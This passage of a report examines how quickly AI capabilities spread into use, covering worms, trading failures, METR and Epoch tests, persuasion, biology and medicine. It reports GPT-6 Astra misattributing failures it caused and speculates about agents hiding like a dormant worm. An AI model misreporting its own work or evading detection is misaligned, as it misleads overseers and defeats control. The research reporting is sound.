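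Much of the difference in speed came from whether the infrastructure was already in place, whether each user had to choose to adopt, and whether anyone had to reorganise work.

| Case | Was the infrastructure in place? | Did each user have to choose? | Did anyone have to reorganise work? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | No | Yes | Yes, for the larger gains | About two decades from under 5% to 50% of factory power |
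| Trying generative AI | Mostly | Yes, at little cost | No | About two years to 45% of US adults |
| Slammer | Yes | No | No | Ten minutes to over 90% of vulnerable computers |
| Knight Capital | Yes | Only Knight | No | 45 minutes to 4 million trades |

Adoption can take years instead of decades when the infrastructure is in place and a free trial is available, and only minutes when nobody has to choose. Four cases are too few for reliable estimates, especially since writers on technology remember these because they were extreme, but they show how the mechanisms differ.

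These cases also suggest why harm can arrive sooner than benefit. Factory owners had to adopt electricity before they gained from it, but computers were infected without their owners deciding anything. Useful software can occasionally reach people without a decision on their part too, when a supplier upgrades the model behind a service they already use.

### How far the analogies hold

Electrification is a weak guide to the cost of starting to use AI. Most offices already have computers and network connections, so they can use a chatbot without rebuilding their premises. David warned against taking his comparison of computers with dynamos too literally. The comparison is more useful for understanding reorganisation. An insurer may connect a model to its claims system in an afternoon and still need a year to decide who is responsible for a wrong payment. However, AI might help with this kind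 of work, whereas electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them. We cannot infer from the history of motors how much time that would save.

Slammer and Knight's router were too narrow to be good models of AI agents. Slammer could exploit only one flaw, and it attacked through a network port that hardly anyone needed for essential traffic, so operators could block the port with little disruption. The router could only trade shares. Neither program could look for another route when people intervened, and people stopped both. The programs also didn't result from a capability jump. Knight's faulty function was years old, and Slammer's author borrowed much of the code from a published example. The cases are evidence of how quickly software can act once it is running, but not of how quickly people put a new ability to use.

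A capable agent would also face limits that did not apply to Slammer. The worm was small enough to run on any computer it infected, while the most capable AI models need specialised hardware. An agent that depended on such a model could not multiply every few seconds, and the model's operators might be able to cut off its access. Permissions also limit what software can do. Knight could flood the market only because it already had direct access to the exchanges, which a stranger with the same code would not have had.

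In other respects, Slammer's narrowness limited the damage. Moore and colleagues note that if it had used a port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. They also describe a more sophisticated worm that would stop spreading after ten minutes and lie dormant. Defenders might then need hours or days to identify the attack and might never find many of the infected machines. An agent able to change its methods could hide this way more easily.

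Human intervention came too late to prevent most of the damage in either case. Moore and colleagues therefore called for defences that detect and block worms automatically. The SEC faulted Knight for not linking its financial limits to a control that would stop orders without waiting for a person. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had not added one to the router.

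## Controlled tests of AI on office, software and research work

Slammer and Knight's router each did one narrow job, but employers want AI models to do many different jobs. A model with high benchmark scores may still produce unusable work. Controlled tests help distinguish friction from missing capability because testers can remove much of the friction by giving the model access, information and money, then judge what it produces.

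### Software development

The best-known trial tested tools that developers have since replaced. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone can inspect and change. They completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

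An October 2026 opinion piece in The National still cited this result as evidence that the bottleneck is "increasingly organisational". But no company had to connect its data or redesign its workflows for the trial. The developers had direct access to the tools, and using them didn't save time. Perhaps the models weren't good enough for large, mature projects, or the developers, who had only moderate experience with AI, hadn't yet learned to use the tools well.

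METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), while new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include a possible slowdown. The returning developers may have gained from better models, practice or both.

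METR considers these data unreliable, chiefly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably put off other developers. The missing tasks are likely to be the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than measured. Consistent with this view, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

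Workers' own estimates are far higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The gap exists partly because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to the project. METR suspects that even the lower figures are too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, and METR is confident that the two whose public work it could inspect were overstating. Respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, around when the first trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group of people.

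Developers therefore probably work faster with newer tools, but METR has not been able to determine how much faster. A trial of single tasks also can't show whether their employers end up with more finished software.

### Office and freelance work

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work and holds them to the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published on 17 November, reports that none of six models met that standard. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and even the two models that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index fell short.

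In an earlier round, in October, Epoch tested models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools as employees do, and Epoch graded their output against the criteria it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if it had come from an employee.

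Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own limit had caused them. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics to copy from but produced a chart cluttered with too much information.

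When AI work is only two-thirds right, a person still has to find and fix every mistake, so who does the job changes little. Once the work is good enough, that can change quickly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that models have mastered also makes the average score understate their progress. The results come from 11 tasks at one small organisation, which also graded them, so they are weak evidence about offices in general.

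The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, worth $600 each on average. A project counts as automated only if human graders judge the AI's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index began. Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, roughly double the 8.3% scored by the company's Opus 4.8. The Decoder gives the top score as 16.1% and says the whole rise happened within eight months.

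Across 240 projects, this is an increase from about 6 acceptable deliveries to about 38. The newer models also had better software around them, so lower integration friction may explain part of the gain. Still, a near-doubling from one model to another looks more like a jump than steady progress, even though Fable 5 failed on more than four in five projects.

### Original research

Research is harder to test because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent each paper's central question and had the original authors grade its answer as conference reviewers. One question was about language models' personas, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables receives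 unfamiliar data.

The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness. For each question it had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments on rented processors, and open web access. It did all the engineering itself, except for one harness bug that the researchers fixed. It reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted it would get stuck in a loop of errors.

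The papers it wrote were much worse. On a scale from 1 to 6, one received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but abandoned the most ambitious ones after experiments that were too small to be conclusive. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. AI reviewing tools pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

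Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software to see whether a better harness would help. Nearly all of the failures recurred.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and were co-authors of the study. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI will spread slowly, are also co-authors. A score of 1 out of 6 is still far from success, but these limitations are a reason to want more graders. The study also does not show how much AI development depends on original ideas. Some of that work consists of improving a measured score, and Kirgis and colleagues cite several such tasks on which agents have already beaten human experts.

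### Thousands of short tasks

The broadest test suggests that there may be few sudden capability jumps for deployment friction to smooth. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made more than 60,000 judgments of AI answers to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. An answer counted as a success if it was at least minimally sufficient without edits. Among tasks that take a person an hour and a half, models succeeded at about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

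AI's success rate varies by occupation. Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, an article for MIT's business school, gives rates of under 50% for legal tasks and over 70% for tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. The second figure covers only the written tasks in those trades, not the physical work.

Mertens and colleagues distinguish a "crashing wave", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow set of tasks, from a "rising tide", in which it improves gradually at most of them. They find mostly a rising tide. An important piece of evidence is that success rates fell by only six or seven percentage points when tasks became ten times longer, so there was no sharp limit on length above which models failed. If there had been such a limit, each new model might have raised it and suddenly mastered all the tasks just beyond the old one.

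That doesn't rule out other kinds of jumps. Suppose a new model mastered 300 of the 6,000 tasks that earlier models had failed, such as all the tasks in one profession. Average success would rise by five points, half the gain of those five quarters, and the curve would still look smooth. Comparing tasks by length wouldn't reveal the jump either if the 300 tasks were of all lengths. Separate results for each occupation and each new model would be a better check. The figures also end in 2025, before the sudden gains on ARC-AGI-3.

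Gradual progress on tasks can also produce faster progress on whole jobs. If a job consists of ten tasks that must all succeed, and failures are independent, a 70% success rate on each task completes the job about 3% of the time. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if recent trends continue. At those rates, the job would succeed 28% to 74% of the time. Real failures are rarely independent, and people can correct mistakes, but the example shows why a firm might find AI models of little use for years and then find them very useful.

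Mertens told Murray that gradual change "gives us time". This argument differs from the one about friction because, if abilities improve gradually, their effects will be gradual too, whether or not anything slows adoption. It gives no reason to expect that time if an ability arrives suddenly.

### Persuasion

A model faces far fewer obstacles between testing and real-world use when its task requires only conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI that argued for it.

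The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. They had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

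In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human speed and shortened its messages, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. A messaging service could perhaps add friction deliberately by imposing similar limits on automated accounts, but an AI that only equals a champion debater can still hold thousands of conversations at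 once.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An effect on new donations was also gone after about four and a half months. Lasting political influence would therefore probably take repeated contact, but fraud only requires the victim to trust the fraudster until the money is transferred.

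Hackenburg and colleagues also paid people to take part, which removed the main obstacle. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is a lot to ask of a stranger who gets an unexpected message. Outside the experiment, a persuader also needs accounts that get past a platform's checks. These frictions are real, but overcoming them does not require the target's employer, government or bank to adopt AI.

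### Which shortfalls are friction

When a model fails even though testers have supplied access, information and money, the most likely cause is a lack of capability. Most of the failures in research and office work were of this kind. For example, Kirgis and colleagues' agents could have paid for more experiments but didn't. In legal work, models failed more than half of the tasks even with all the necessary information. Lawyers' slow adoption of AI looks like institutional caution, but these failures would have given even a law firm with no rules at all good reason to wait.

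Deployment friction consists mostly of obstacles that the testers removed. In ordinary use, the information for a task may be incomplete, hard to connect or subject to regulation, as Murray points out, and somebody has to check the AI's work. Laboratory work adds physical obstacles, which novices face even with good instructions. The time developers need to learn a new tool is also friction, but METR's trials can't separate its effect from that of model quality.

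A better model can supply missing capability to every firm at once. Any delay that remains is friction, and only friction can spread out the effects of the jump. Controlled tests cannot measure how long friction lasts, because testers remove most of it before they begin.

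## Trials and timelines where work is physical or regulated

Even if testers give an AI model data, money and network access, they cannot give its user the manual skill that comes from practice. Researchers have measured this obstacle most directly in biology laboratories.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in the summer of 2025. Working alone, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that modelled how a specialist would make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters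 that normally block dangerous biology questions. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are far too few to show that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

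Partial progress is more informative because more people achieved it. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On one core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. In an unplanned additional analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have done anything from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it, but it most likely helped a little.

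The researchers made the work easier than it would be in real life by supplying the building, equipment and materials, which a novice would otherwise have to obtain. They also blocked email and messaging, which made the work harder because nobody could ask or pay an expert for help.

These results are weak evidence about the models of 2026, because the participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A co-author recalled in an essay for METR (2026) that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. A team of four had worked on the trial for more than a year, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Friction gives people time to respond to a danger only if they can measure it faster than it grows, and trials like this one take longer than the time between model releases. The co-author proposes running them about twice a year.

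Newer trials have not filled the gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI developer Reflection in November 2026, describes a small test of whether the company's model helped novices write a plan. The test included no laboratory work and had too few participants for a statistically significant result. Reflection's laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

A second look at the 2025 trial suggests that newer models might do better. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Part of what looked like the difficulty of physical work was therefore a lack of capability in the models.

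The remaining difficulty is probably harder to remove. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show how to carry out the physical steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but on tasks done entirely on a computer. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan. These ratios measure different things from the 1.4 in the physical trial, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much physical laboratory work holds people back.

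*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. But laboratory skill is only one obstacle. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

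### People who already have skill and equipment

People doing physical work have to acquire skills, staff and equipment before they start, and then each experiment takes time. A novice faces both delays. A government weapons programme with trained staff and working laboratories has already dealt with the first, so a better model can be useful to it straight away.

Anthropic's assessment of its own model reflects this difference. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams trying to develop new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. The publicly available version has filters that restrict such help. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the few world-leading specialists such a project would need,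 but said this was much less obvious than for earlier models. It also treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, because it cannot confidently rule this out.

The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in protecting crops from disease. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists, each worked with an expert in using AI and had 16 hours to design a strategy. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed every specialist team. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

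Six teams are a tiny sample, and the plans existed only on paper. Anthropic could not test any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory. In a separate trial with a weapons scenario, teams reported the least help with obtaining and producing the material, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also found that users with more expertise got more out of the model. Expertise helps people ask better questions and catch errors, which is another reason the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial are a poor guide to what a professional team could do.

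Suppose planning a project takes 72.5 working days, the average of the graders' estimates, and the laboratory work that follows takes 250. If AI cuts the planning to two days, the project falls from 322.5 days to 252, a saving of about 22%. For a team that could have done the planning anyway, the saving is limited because the laboratory work still takes 250 days. But if the team lacked a specialist and could not have started without one, AI makes a year-long project possible.

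Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. For those states, the remaining delay is mostly the time the experiments take. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is so far no public evidence that an AI agent has started its own biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

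### Hospitals and new drugs

In medicine, rules and professional habits add to the physical delays. Bengio and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. By contrast, medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training for doctors. If a developer releases a new model every four months, a tool that takes four years to reach patients will be twelve versions behind when it arrives, unless the approval also covers updates.

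Radiology is the best-known case in which a forecast of rapid replacement failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. He has since withdrawn that prediction. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016.

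Friction only partly explains why radiologists' jobs have persisted. The Mayo Clinic adopted AI eagerly and still hired more radiologists, so slow purchasing cannot explain the hiring there. The tools may have handled only part of the job, or demand for scans may have grown, but figures from one hospital group are not enough to determine which. They do show that jobs people expected to disappear may remain even when an institution adopts AI quickly.

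Drug development is slow for more physical reasons. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, points out that any drug approved by 2030 is already in development. Unless the approval system changes, a drug that AI discovers tomorrow is therefore unlikely to reach the market by then, even if AI capabilities jump sharply today. This prediction is unusually solid because it depends on how long the process takes and hardly at all on how good AI becomes. Epoch AI expects digital research to advance proportionally more than physical research over the same period.

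Anthropic recently set 950 AI agents to search a huge database of DNA sequences, and in 21 hours they finished an analysis that can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. They found a repeating pattern that might lead to a new gene-editing tool. But Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the researchers have not determined what the sequences do, and that a scientist at the University of Copenhagen claims his unpublished research had already found essentially the same thing.

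Clinical trials would delay a surge of new drugs and also make it more gradual, because some trials run longer than others and a shortage of patients and clinics would hold some drugs back. If all trials took equally long, they would delay the surge without smoothing it. Hospitals and regulators would at least know about the surge in advance, since every drug has to go through trials first.

### Robotaxis

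Driverless taxis have moved further from demonstration to regular business than most physical AI systems. In 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a race organised by the US military's research agency. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. In October 2020, 15 years after the race, the project's successor, Waymo, opened a service without human drivers to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona.

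Growth was much faster after that. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, five times as many as a year earlier. By February 2026, Waymo reported over 400,000 a week in six American metropolitan areas. Someone judging robotaxis by their first 15 years would have expected slow progress to continue, like the observer of electric motors in 1915.

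The service also expanded to new driving conditions one at a time. In 2025, Second Thoughts noted that Waymo's cars still did not take passengers on freeways or drive in snow. Freeway rides began in some cities that November. Some problems appear only once a system is in use. For example, Waymo cars that had crowded into a parking lot at night once started honking at one another incessantly, which upset the neighbours.

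Experts cited by Bengio and colleagues expect autonomous vehicle use to remain limited in 2030 because of public resistance, missing infrastructure and regulation. Expanding the fleet takes factories and depots, but a sudden improvement in the driving model could reach the cars already on the road through a software update. If the new model could drive in snow, for example, the company would need to run tests and perhaps get permits before using it, but would not need to replace the cars.

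### Which waits could shrink

Some of these delays come from the physical world and others from rules that people could change, although most activities involve both.

| Activity | Physical waits | Waits due to rules and institutions | How AI might shorten them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | Growth of organisms, learning manual skills | Safety approvals, checks by suppliers | Fewer experiments, automated equipment |
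| New drugs | Time for benefits and side effects to appear | Required trial stages, review queues | Better candidates, so fewer failed trials |
| AI tools in hospitals | Few, if the computers are already there | Approval, training, liability | Easier integration and training |
| Robotaxis | Building cars and depots, test driving | Permits, insurance, public acceptance | More testing in simulation |

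Construction also causes physical delays. A chip factory, for example, takes three to five years to build, which also limits the supply of computing power.

The Covid-19 vaccines show how much time a change in procedure can save. Regulators authorised the first ones in 2020, less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they usually run one after another, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. But tens of thousands of volunteers still had to take a vaccine or a placebo, and researchers had to wait until enough of them fell ill to compare the groups. Governments could make similar changes to get the benefits of AI sooner, though they would lose some of the time now used to catch dangerous mistakes.

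AI can shorten a physical process without speeding up any single step. Suppose a project needs twelve rounds of experiments, each lasting three weeks. If a model chooses the experiments well enough to need only four rounds, the work takes 12 weeks instead of 36. Running experiments side by side could save more. According to the review of AI and biosecurity, AI systems have already planned and carried out physical experiments on their own, using automated equipment. But a project still needs at least one round, and a model that misjudges which experiments matter may have to repeat them.

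An AI agent can also get physical work done without a robot by hiring people, such as a contract laboratory or a courier. These people have the practical skills that Hong and colleagues' novices lacked. The agent needs only money, a way to communicate and someone willing to accept the job. This could remove much of the delay in finding and organising workers, but they would still take as long as they do now to build a wall or run an experiment. They can also ask what the work is for and refuse to do it.

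## Surveys and usage records from firms and workers

Surveys and usage records measure how many people use AI in ordinary life, how much they use it, and with what results, whereas controlled tests measure what people can do with AI once testers have given it to them. Some researchers repeat the same survey questions every few weeks or months, so their data can also show whether use climbs steadily or jumps when a new model comes out.

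### How many firms and workers use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", and the share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7% in 2023 to about 10%. The bureau then began asking about AI use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a firm that only drafts emails with AI now counts. With the new wording, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The share reached 22% by July.

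The new wording nearly doubled the figure immediately. It was introduced in the same month that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers considered a major advance. Joining the data from before and after the change would therefore show adoption jumping right after an important release, although most of the jump came from the new wording.

Surveys of workers show more AI use than surveys of businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that, at about the same time, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. If both figures are right, at least a fifth of the workers who use AI have employers that don't report using it. This estimate is rough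 because the two surveys cover different groups, but it supports the AI Futures Project's argument that individuals often start using AI before their employers do.

McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI, compared with about one in five US firms in the Census data. Most respondents were executives, and many worked for very large companies, so these adoption levels are weak evidence about ordinary firms.

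Among organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling AI agents (using them beyond trials) rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller organisations it stayed at about 22%. Both groups could buy the same agents, so differences between firms spread adoption out over time.

### How much of the work AI does

The survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming described earlier now supplies quarterly data to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* compares the third quarter of 2024 with the second quarter of 2026. The share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. The share of all work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share saved by AI rose from 1.6% to 2.2%.

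If users work average hours, each saved about two and a quarter hours in a 40-hour week at both the start and the end of the period, based on dividing the total time saved by the number of users. Nearly all the growth in time saved came from additional users, even though the models had improved greatly. Newcomers may save less time than early enthusiasts, which would hide larger gains among the enthusiasts. The figures are also workers' own estimates. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports a similar amount from a separate household survey, in which about a third of those who used AI at work said it cut one or two hours from their tasks.

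Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) draws on nearly 14,000 workers, who reported which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they performed and which of those AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one in five workers used AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by most of the workers who performed them.

Some of this shallow use clearly comes from friction. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, although a common method of predicting adoption from job content gives 61%. These workers handle sensitive records, and privacy rules and the risk of serious errors probably hold them back. Special education teachers, who seem freer to choose how they prepare their work, used AI at about double the predicted rate. People who had used AI for at least six months also used it for more of their tasks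 than newer users did. Adoption lags therefore vary greatly even between people doing the same job, and this variation makes AI's impact more gradual.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey in which Epoch and the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten common tasks. One in five said AI now did all or most of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor. A single task is usually a small part of a job, so this doesn't mean one in five had replaced a colleague with AI.

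The same workers used 66% of AI's output with minor edits or none, but only 6% unchanged. Epoch got much worse results when it tested models on its own staff's work, and would have rejected or revised every piece. The difference is probably partly because workers choose what to give AI, and they may also accept work that Epoch would not. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

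### Where the gains stop

Even when AI makes workers much faster, their employers may gain little. The clearest evidence comes from software companies, which keep detailed records of who wrote what and when.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output within twelve months by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

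The doubling took ten months under nearly ideal conditions, since the company was keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI itself, because part of the doubling came from company-wide changes. The gain was concentrated in newer code. In projects dating from before 2022, it was about 12% and not statistically significant.

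People could not check code as fast as AI helped them write it. The company's pull requests tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The company then moved much of the checking to AI. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated review covered 84%, up from about 19%.

This resembles the earlier example of a firm that drops its approval step once drafting becomes fast enough. Human checking would have slowed the company down, so the company relaxed it. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring. However, as He and colleagues point out, this measure would miss security incidents and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

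In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers one year earlier, and measured the change at each stage between writing code and releasing a product. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

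| Stage | Output with AI autocomplete alone | Output with autocomplete and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 times | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 1.5 times | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 1.1 times | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. If the arriving work becomes x times larger and human effort stays the same, the values they fitted to the autocomplete data make that stage's output

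(0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times larger. However large x becomes, the result never exceeds about 1.59. Applying the formula to all five stages after the writing of code shows that even unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9%.

Releases rose by more than this because agents also prepare pull requests and do other work beyond writing code. The bottleneck therefore depends as much on the tools as on the organisation, and it moves when a better AI model can take over another stage. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, so the 9% illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

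They also found that developers launched more new apps in most of four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI.

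An earlier study of code on GitHub, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), found an even wider gap. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions (small units of a program) in the United States but had raised programmers' output by only 3.6%.

Mathematics has the same problem. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI cautioned that the other results could contain errors, so specialists have to check them by hand, and many topics have few specialists. Lean removes much of this work, but mathematicians still have to decide whether a correct result is new or worth building on.

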